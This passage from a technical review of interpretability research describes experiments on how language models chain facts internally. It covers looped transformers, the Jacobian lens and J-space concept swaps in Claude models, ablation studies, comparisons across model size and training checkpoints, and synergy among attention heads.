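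Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained ordinary and looped transformers from scratch. The ordinary ones struggled to combine facts that training had never combined, while the looped ones learned to do it. They did so in three stages: they memorised, then handled new combinations of facts they had practised combining, and finally combined facts that had only appeared alone. With extra passes at test time, the looped transformers could also answer questions that needed more hops than any in training.

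Looping does not guarantee success, however. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer that learned its training set perfectly after 3,000 rounds but remained unreliable on new combinations, especially of facts outside the practised set. Layer order can't have been the reason it failed, because the intermediate entity was available before the second pass and the network could retrieve any single fact in one pass. The researchers then tested whether making the intermediate more like the vector for an ordinary input word helped, so they suspected the same kind of mismatch as Balesni and colleagues did.

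Astra reportedly uses a looped design, and Fortune (2026) reported AI safety experts' concern that this makes models harder to control. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that it makes three or four passes. Subramani thinks looping may explain much of Astra's improvement, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka disagrees, and calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" that shouldn't get the credit for a good model. Astra and Sol may also differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show how much looping contributes. The experiments on small networks are better evidence that looping helps with two-step reasoning.

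### Which conditions matter

Scale is the hardest condition to isolate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger networks learned in fewer steps but still failed on facts that training had never combined. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models with up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Each test prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each person, named another born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would score 33%.

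Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Without that text, every model could retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time. All the necessary facts were in the prompt, so the models didn't fail for lack of a second stored copy. General text at this scale seems to put only weak pressure on a model to chain facts silently, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding multi-step examples early in training. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt supplied the facts as tables and repeated the problem. Some combination of size, data and later training evidently produces the skill, but we can't tell which matters most.

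The need to chain facts is therefore not enough to produce a reusable intermediate result. Variety in the training data is the best-supported condition, since Wang and colleagues changed the proportion of two-hop facts without changing the network. Depth matters because the second lookup must happen in layers after the first, and those layers must also contain the fact it retrieves. Sharing weights between layers makes the same facts available in later layers, which is why it helps most with facts that training never combined. None of these conditions ensures that the second lookup can use the first one's output format.

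Most of these experiments also trace an intermediate result to only one use. A network that identifies Lennon as a step in naming his spouse might use a different internal pattern for him when giving his birthplace. Anthropic tested for this possibility by swapping internal patterns in Claude.

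## Measurements inside Claude of a shared set of representations

To swap "spider" for "ant" inside a language model, researchers first have to find the pattern of activity that represents each animal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found such patterns with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in Claude's vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. They then tested whether Claude uses these directions to link reasoning steps and whether different operations share them.

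Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layers are renumbered from 0 to 100, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through the model.

### How the lens works

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The remaining layers pass the change on, and attention carries it to later positions. The final layer's vector therefore shifts at position t and at positions after it. If t′ is any one of these positions and δ is small enough, the shift is approximately

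Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The fraction stands for a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one number in the final vector changes when we change one number in the intermediate vector.

A Jacobian computed on one text depends heavily on what that text asks for. In the sentence about webs, strengthening "spider" should make "8" more likely, because the sentence asks about legs. In a sentence about diet, the same change should favour "insects". What the different contexts are most likely to have in common is a tendency to say the word "spider" itself, so an average over many contexts should bring it out. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions within them:

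J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps. These rescale the vector ("norm"), use the matrix W_U to give every token a score, and turn the scores into probabilities ("softmax"):

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

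The top few tokens form a readable list of what the activation makes the model more likely to output. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, called its *J-lens vector*.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every activation as if it were in the final layer's format. This works well near the end of a model and badly in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied both methods to a prompt about web-spinning animals in a small open model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21. A third method, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. It tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps, which a study of chained reasoning needs. On a prompt where Claude had to identify Mars before giving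 its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the average estimates. Let y be the average of the final-layer vectors at the present and later positions. If the activations h followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then

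J_ℓ = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h, so the lens would be the best linear predictor of the model's eventual output. But real activations aren't Gaussian and real layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model, the errors from both grow with distance from the output, which helps explain why the lens shows mostly noise in early layers.

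They also found that a small fraction of position pairs dominates the average. In many of these pairs, the two positions are the same or close together. Most of the others involve a few positions that strongly affect many later ones or are strongly affected by many earlier ones. A word in the readout is therefore often one that the model is inclined to say soon, rather than at any point in the future.

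### The J-space and the swap

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and combinations of them can reproduce almost any activation. Saying that an activation consists of J-lens vectors therefore means little without a limit on how many it can use. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, without subtracting any. An algorithm approximates a given activation with such a combination, which is called the activation's J-space part, and whatever is left over is the remainder. Both parts use the same artificial neurons, so the J-space has no separate location within a layer.

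The swap uses just two J-lens vectors, v_s for the source concept and v_t for the target. Put side by side, they form a matrix V. The researchers first measure how much of each vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts:

c = V†h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, separates the two amounts even when the vectors overlap, and σ exchanges the amounts. If an activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. The rest of the activation stays the same. A "double strength" swap makes twice the change, which here would leave −4 units of "spider" and 9.5 of "ant".

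### Chaining: intermediate results that later steps use

In the sentence about webs, "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The method also worked when the intermediate result was a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was in the readout before Claude had begun the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another test, the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". When they swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", Claude gave the Chinese word for "long".

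A single example could succeed by luck, so the researchers also tried 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the true intermediate with a random one from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of cases. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, as we would expect if Claude first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

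These tests show that J-lens vectors can redirect a chain of reasoning, but a concept might also have other representations that do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For example, they represented China by averaging Claude's activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracting the average for all the intermediates. They split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

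They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts, using each part separately. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the one implied by the new intermediate in 61% of cases, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 28%. Even that effect seems to have depended on the J-space, because later layers could compute the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the success rate fell to 6%.

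This is the paper's strongest evidence that Claude chains facts through a particular format. It also bears on Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that the pattern that makes a model output a name doesn't match the pattern the next lookup needs. The J-lens picks out patterns that tend to produce a word, and Claude's later layers can evidently use many of them as inputs. About two-fifths of the swaps still failed. Some of those answers may have come from stored shortcuts that bypass the intermediate step, and others from patterns that the lens captures poorly.

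### Two intermediate steps in arithmetic

A chain with two hidden results gives a stricter test, because the results should appear in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly. None of the three results appeared in the readout in the first third of the model. The first result, 21, reached the top of the list around layer 71. The second, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the final answer, 49, reached the top only in the last few layers.

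A separate intervention confirmed the order. The researchers took the average difference between activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 altered it around layer 79, and changing 49 altered it only near the end of the network.

Inserting the same number at two different stages of this problem led Sonnet 4.5 to different answers. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The later layers therefore carried out whatever steps remained. If the inserted number had simply pushed Claude towards a particular output, the stage wouldn't have mattered. The readout also contained "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

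The first addition worked differently. Swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect, so Claude apparently added them outside the J-space and put only the result there. A well-practised sum of two small numbers may have its own circuit. To be useful for chaining, the J-space needs to carry only the results that later steps depend on.

### General operations: one concept with many uses

To test whether different operations use the same pattern, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for different facts about the same country, such as France's capital, language and continent. They then made exactly the same swap, from France to China, in every prompt. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and Anthropic adds that a prompt about the currency gave the yuan.

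The full experiment covered four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, which allow 12 possible swaps, and each swap was tested with four operations, for a total of 192 trials. The swap made the target's answer Claude's top choice in 76 trials (40%), and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%). *J-Space* sensibly treats this as good evidence that different operations reuse a concept, but not that the concept's J-lens vector fully controls the answer.

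Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, compared with none of the 48 between number words. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded, and swaps between animals rarely did. When a swap failed, Claude usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, often with the target's answer ranked lower among its possible answers. These swaps seem to have pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

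Failures were most common when the J-lens vector for the original concept was only weakly present, since exchanging two small amounts changes little. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures with number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a shared format that doesn't line up with the vectors for single number words. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, so we can't conclude from the failures whether Claude has separate representations for different uses of a number.

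The successful swaps are good evidence for a common format across contexts, which the second demand, applying general operations in new contexts, should favour. They don't show simultaneous broadcast, because each prompt asked for only one fact. He and Wu's small networks passed a harder test, in which three receivers used one altered message in three different ways. The prompts about France also named the country, so Claude didn't have to work it out.

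Some of Claude's components suggest how a general operation could use this format. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the input and output of a small learned unit that approximates part of a layer. Its input responded to "water" in several languages together with common French words, and its output promoted "eau", the French word for water. They found similar units for the French words for "love" and "game". Each unit combines a language-independent concept with information about which language the text needs.

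### What bypasses the J-space

We could learn little about which demands favour the J-space if Claude used it for everything, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for tasks that need the same information but use it differently. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named the language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the accompanying question. Claude then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also replaced "Hola" with "Bonjour" and the peseta with the franc.

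Yet Claude continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The passage was unchanged, so attention could supply its grammar and vocabulary without using the swapped pattern.

This experiment combines the two demands better than the France experiment, because Claude had to infer the language and several operations then used the result. It covered only eight passages, but when a question required the language's name, the answer changed to match the swap on essentially every trial.

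Another experiment used the length of a line. Earlier research had shown that Claude tracks how many characters a line contains, which lets it break lines in the right place. In a passage with lines of about 46 characters, no numbers appeared in the readout while Claude continued the text. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and Claude answered 46. They then swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, and the answer became 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

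The table summarises the results for the eight language passages and eleven line-length passages.

| Information | Task | In the readout? | Did the swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Name an author, a greeting or an old currency | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | Rarely |
| Language | Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Rarely |
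| Line length | State the number of characters | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at the most positions | Yes |
| Line length | Break the next line in the right place | Almost never | No |

The two bypasses have different explanations. "Spanish" was in the J-space while Claude continued the passage, but the continuation didn't depend on it. The line length wasn't in the J-space during ordinary continuation, so the swap had almost nothing to change. The "Spanish" case shows that finding a concept with the J-lens doesn't establish that Claude is using it for the task.

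Both results fit the prediction that networks will use private circuits for routine work, since continuing a text in its own language and breaking lines are very common tasks. Claude has probably rarely had to give the first letter of a character count in training. A general circuit for spelling numbers can produce that letter, but only if it receives the count in a form it can use.

The same concept can also serve different functions at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that hinted at something, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the later J-space layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier layers left Claude able to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for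 a different country. Claude seems to need the early representation to rule out an answer, but not to give that answer.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out what depends on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any token that the intact model was about to output, so that they wouldn't just delete its answer. They tested three strengths of ablation, each covering a different range of layers.

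The intact model answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, while the heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Ablation affected predictions on ordinary text much less, and the model still made a sensible prediction at most positions. The errors tended to occur where a prediction depended on something Claude had inferred from the context. For example, the model needed a botanist's nationality to predict how a passage about a species name would continue, and the ablated model wrote something plausible but generic.

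The researchers also ran a battery of 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected these:

- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- finding the odd one out in a list
- finding an answer in a given passage
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

On other tasks, performance fell well below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These tasks included two-hop questions, analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet.

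Some of these results fit the demand for chaining very well, especially the collapse on two-hop questions. It is harder to explain why performance also fell on trivia, which may need only one fact, and on translation, which is surely among Claude's most practised skills. Most of the spared tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy words from a text, whereas the impaired ones usually required it to produce the content itself. The need to generate an answer may explain part of the pattern, in addition to the number of reasoning steps or the novelty of the combination.

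Mathematics provides a cleaner comparison because the problems stayed the same. Claude solved school-level word problems either immediately or after writing out its reasoning, and ablating the J-space impaired it much less when it wrote out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. The difference is good evidence that the J-space helps with silent chaining in particular. It also implies that training a model to reason in writing could reduce the pressure to chain results internally.

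### Where in the model the shared patterns appear

The J-lens produced meaningful readouts from about layer 38 to layer 92. Readouts from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers showed the token Claude was about to produce. Within this range, the same word often ranked first at several consecutive token positions, as we would expect of a concept that applies to a whole passage.

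This pattern makes sense for chaining, because later layers can use an intermediate result only if it appears early enough. But the lower boundary might come from the method. According to Yan and colleagues, the lens's linear approximation is least accurate in the early layers, which are furthest from the output. A common format could exist there without the lens detecting it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the boundary in a way that didn't rely on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, e_A and e_B:

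(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They raised α gradually from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. When the mixture was evenly balanced, the activation for most individual sentences ended up close to one of the two countries instead of halfway between them. The J-space part of the activation switched somewhat earlier and more sharply than the rest.

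So something changes near layer 38, regardless of what the lens can detect in earlier layers. A clear choice between two countries is also useful if later operations have to look up a capital or a language, because a mixture of the two would give no sensible answer. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test because their theory predicts that contents enter the brain's workspace in an all-or-nothing way. In their commentary, they accept that Claude shows a similar transition but say it is unclear whether its capacity limits resemble the brain's.

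### How much fits

To estimate how much the J-space holds, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Together, the vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in an activation beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation in Claude's activity therefore lies outside the handful of word-like patterns active at that moment. *J-Space* warns against reading the 10% figure as a tenth of the model's dimensions or a tenth of its information.

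Much of what lies outside the J-space appears to be bookkeeping. The researchers used another method, the sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into a large dictionary of features. After excluding features that simply trigger the next word, they found that at most about 15% of the remaining features lined up well with the J-space. The others include a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a countdown loop. A model needs such details, but few of its other operations would use them.

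The figure of 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because several vectors can belong to one idea. After Claude had read only the word "shark", its readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave it lists of 80 words and checked which ones were among the top 25 tokens of the readout at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read so far appeared anywhere in the band of layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer.

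When all the words in a list came from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout after Claude had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The J-space apparently represented the category through its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout almost immediately.

The limit also depends on what Claude is doing with the contents. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to copy out a sentence while thinking about two other things. Two simple concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token position about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a small calculation rarely did. When one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. When Claude had only the calculation to think about while copying, the answer reached the top five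 tokens somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when Claude also had to think about a concept.

This resembles the interference that Musslick and colleagues found between tasks with shared representations, but is fairly mild, perhaps because Claude can put different results at different positions or layers.

### Whether many parts are connected to it

To find out how strongly the rest of the network responds to these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues passed J-lens vectors through the block of neurons in the next layer and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced about ten times as large an output as random directions. The directions in which individual neurons write their results produced no larger an output than random ones.

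They also compared each neuron's input weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from the neighbouring layer. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the middle band and 60–65% within it.

Attention also affects the contents of the J-space. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle band that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. At the worst-affected layers, disabling these heads left 67% of the original top 25 tokens in the readout, while disabling an equal number of random heads left 86%. Disabling the selected heads changed Claude's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The selected heads therefore mattered much more for the contents of the J-space than for predicting ordinary text.

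Some of the tenfold amplification may come from how the lens works, because it selects directions partly by their effect on the final output. Directions that later layers ignore would tend to have little effect, so they would be less likely to stand out. The result supports broad access to the J-space, but it is weaker evidence for reuse than the swaps, because strong connections don't show whether a pattern has the same meaning in different components.

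The J-space's broadcast is also looser than the broadcast in global workspace theory, which reaches every specialised module. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a language model may instead consist of many circuits of varying complexity, some of which the workspace never affects directly. We don't yet know what fraction of Claude's operations can access the J-space.

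### What the lens leaves out

The most obvious limitation is that each J-lens vector stands for a single token. "Photosynthesis" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens can show only a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with a *template lens*. They collected passages that led up to a given word, averaged Claude's activations just before the word would appear, and adjusted the average to bring out what distinguished that word from others.

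The new template lens could find and swap longer words. When Claude had to name the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed its answer from Russian to German, but swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. In tests with 112 swaps, the ordinary J-lens became much less effective as words got longer, while the template lens did not. Some of the J-lens's failures must therefore come from its vocabulary rather than from a lack of sharing in the model. However, the template lens sometimes reads out the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* has since extended readouts and swaps to concepts of several tokens in models that also process images.

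The lens also produces only a list. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell how the model connects them, and if the list also includes a second animal, we can't tell which one has eight legs. Reasoning about several people or objects depends on such connections, so a shared format for chaining probably has more structure than the J-space captures. Some readouts make no sense to human readers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or ideas without a convenient name.

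Researchers have not found what determines which information enters the J-space, though the task clearly matters. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage, it chose a suitable adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while it was reading the same passage. Goyal and colleagues and He and Wu could inspect how information competed to enter their workspaces because they had built that competition themselves. In Claude, nobody has yet identified the components that bring a line length into the J-space when Claude is asked about it but leave it out when Claude only has to start a new line.

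## Whether sharing grows with model size and training

The swaps in Claude used models that had finished training. If the demands of training produce a shared format, the format should strengthen as a model learns, and models that have learned to do more should rely on it more. Researchers can look for this by comparing models of different sizes or *checkpoints*, which are copies of one model saved during training.

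Model size is not a straightforward test, because a larger model trained on the same text faces the same demands as a smaller one but has more capacity for separate solutions. If networks share representations because their capacity is limited, larger models should share less. They should share more only if their size lets them learn more of the chaining and reuse that help predict the text.

### Three sizes of Claude

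In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the swaps on 50 two-hop questions succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models, and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

This is the most direct evidence on size, but it is weak. The gap between 54% and 70% is eight questions. If we treat the results as independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Sonnet and Opus also got the same score, so the scores don't rise steadily.

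The score depends partly on how well the swap suits each model. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models' internal activity, offers J-lenses for 36 models, and its developers noticed that swaps easily overshoot in the smaller ones unless they cover fewer layers, so a setting that works well in Sonnet might be too strong for Haiku. Each two-hop question also tests only one use of the intermediate, so a higher score doesn't show that more parts of the model can read it.

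Gurnee and colleagues also compared how well the models could hold something in mind when told to. The models had to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept or a small calculation, and in another task they had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. The target appeared in the J-lens readout in a substantial fraction of trials with the instruction, and almost never without it. The fraction with the instruction tended to increase with model size. But a smaller model may have failed some of these trials because it got the calculation wrong, and the test didn't check whether anything in the model used the result.

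As models grow, they may add separate circuits alongside the shared format. When the researchers asked models to describe their experiences and removed the ten strongest J-lens patterns from part of the middle layers, Sonnet and Opus still wrote coherently, but Haiku's writing became less coherent before its content changed in any other way. Perhaps more of a small model's ordinary work runs through these patterns, while a larger model has separate circuits for fluent writing. We would expect larger models to add such circuits if sharing causes interference. The difference could also arise because the lens is less precise in Haiku.

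### What the base model already has

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is more informative, because the two have the same design and early training. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to both versions of a production Claude model. When a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical advice, words such as "sorry", "loss" and "grief" reached the top of the readout as each version wrote its reply.

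Both versions could also represent one concept while writing about another. Each was told to copy a sentence while either thinking about or trying not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In both versions, the concept ranked among the top five tokens at some point in the sentence on nearly every trial.

Post-training mostly changed the contents of the J-space. In one example, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, its readout contained "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point, the base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels", which only followed the text.

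Learning to predict text was therefore enough to produce these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues go further and call the J-space "present and load-bearing" in the base model. But their main comparison of the two versions relies on readouts, which can't show that later steps depend on the information read out. In the small transformers of Wang and colleagues, a correct intermediate result was present for some time before the models made much use of it.

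Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the finding does not show when in pretraining the structure emerges, "whether it appears gradually or abruptly, or how it scales with model size". They suggest that smaller models might have an equally rich workspace, a smaller one, a less reliable one or none.

### Following a model through training

An independent researcher has since computed J-lenses for 24 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The release, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, covers all three stages of the model's training and includes a test of how the connection between layer 20 and the model's output develops.

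The test starts with 32 random directions near the output. For each direction v, the researcher used the Jacobian matrix J to calculate which change at layer 20 would push the output that way. The answer always includes v itself, because the residual stream carries every vector forward and each layer only adds to it:

Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. On a scale where 1 means identical, the untrained model scored 0.509 for similarity to the finished one. With v subtracted, the untrained model scored only 0.008, and the score moved steadily towards the finished model's value during training. The transformer's design accounted for about half the apparent resemblance, and training produced nearly all the rest.

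This is good evidence that a model has to learn the translation from its middle layers to its output. It doesn't show when different operations begin to use the same pattern for the same concept, because the random directions don't stand for concepts and the test involved no swaps. A score that only rises can also include sudden jumps.

Comparing checkpoints also requires choosing whether to refit the measuring instrument to each one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a lens fitted to Olmo 3's base model to three later stages of post-training without refitting it. This keeps the instrument constant, but if post-training changed the format of the representations, the lens might miss content that is still there. Refitting avoids this problem, but a change in the readout could then come from the new lens rather than the model.

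Even a refitted lens may become less suitable as a model learns. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, calculated the direction that most increases a token's score in one particular context. They then compared the directions for the same token across contexts. If κ is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, any fixed direction can have an average similarity to them of at most

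√κ

Halfway through the layers of two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Olmo 3 7B, this limit was only 0.30 and 0.35. Gu and colleagues conclude that fixed lenses fail at this depth "increasingly so over training". A weaker J-lens result at a later checkpoint could therefore mean that the model had learned to use context more, without sharing any less. The limit is a smaller problem for the J-lens than it appears, because these directions concern only the next token, whereas the J-lens also covers tokens the model might produce later.

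### Gradual or abrupt

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for a kind of abrupt change that global workspace theory predicts. Rahbar used simple probes at each layer of 12 models to detect properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The index measures how steeply the probes' accuracy rises from layer to layer. Before running the experiments, Rahbar predicted that the index would be higher in larger models of the same family.

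The index did not rise consistently with model size. In the Pythia family, it was 60 for the model with 70 million weights, 173 at 410 million, 176 at 1.4 billion and 158 at 6.9 billion. It also fell from the second-largest GPT-2 model to the largest, and from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger. Rahbar suggests, as an explanation, that larger models have room to spread the same information over more layers, but the margins of error for the three larger Pythia models overlap heavily.

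During training, the index jumped by 67% in the 410-million-weight Pythia model at step 256 of 143,000. The 1.4-billion-weight model had no comparable jump. Its index rose very high, fell to almost zero by step 4,000 and stayed low, although the finished model scored 176 in the comparison of sizes. The result evidently depends heavily on which tests go into the index. In the main comparison, 23% of the estimates also reached the maximum value Rahbar allowed.

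A more stable version would still measure how abruptly a property becomes readable, not how many components share it. A property can become readable abruptly at one layer even if only one later component uses it, and many components can share a pattern that builds up slowly.

A sudden improvement in a model's answers isn't a reliable sign of a sudden internal change either. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives one way that a smooth internal change can produce a sharp jump in performance, and concludes that such jumps "need not imply discontinuous internal learning". To find out when a shared format appears, researchers would have to repeat the swaps at many checkpoints, including those where the model still answers badly.

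The kind of training may matter as much as its length. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) tracked the arrangement of word meanings across 30 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with about 1 billion weights. The arrangement changed less consistently during general pretraining, the longest stage, than during the more focused stage that followed. This fits the idea that particular demands shape representations, but the stages came in a fixed order, so we can't tell how the second would have gone without the first.

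### Synergy in the middle layers

Research on synergy covers more families of models but measures a different kind of integration. Synergy is information that sources provide only in combination, as with the two coins. For example, an *exclusive-or* outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each alone provides 0 bits about the output, and the two together provide 1 bit.

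Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on prompts from six categories of cognitive task. They averaged each attention head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks. In the DeepSeek model, they used *experts*, blocks of neurons that a model activates selectively, instead of heads.

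In every model family, the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the first and last layers were the most redundant. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern, which is consistent with it appearing gradually as Pythia-1B was trained.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off one after another to test whether the synergistic heads mattered. The models' output changed more when the most synergistic heads were switched off first than when heads were switched off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

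Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also retrained only half the heads of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, retraining the more synergistic half improved accuracy much more than retraining the redundant half. With supervised training, which has the model imitate worked examples, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They suggest that imitation mostly adds memorised facts, which a model can store anywhere. That would fit the distinction between general methods and stored answers, but the experiment didn't test where the model stored facts.

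These interventions are good evidence that the synergistic heads are important, but weaker evidence that synergy is the reason, since these heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the random heads could come from any layer. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

The ranking also can't show whether synergy grows with size. It compares each head only with others in the same model, so a model with twice as much synergy everywhere would have the same ranking. The Pythia result therefore shows that training moves the most synergistic heads to the middle, but not that total synergy increases. The researchers also had to work with pairs of heads because, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains, analyzing all the heads together would take too much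 computation. A test of pairs can miss information that depends on three or more heads.

### Sharing across languages

Languages provide a more direct test of a shared format, because they express the same content in different words. A model could store "small" and "large" separately for English, French and Chinese, or it could use one representation of each concept for all three languages. Shared representations would let it use facts in French that it had learned from English text.

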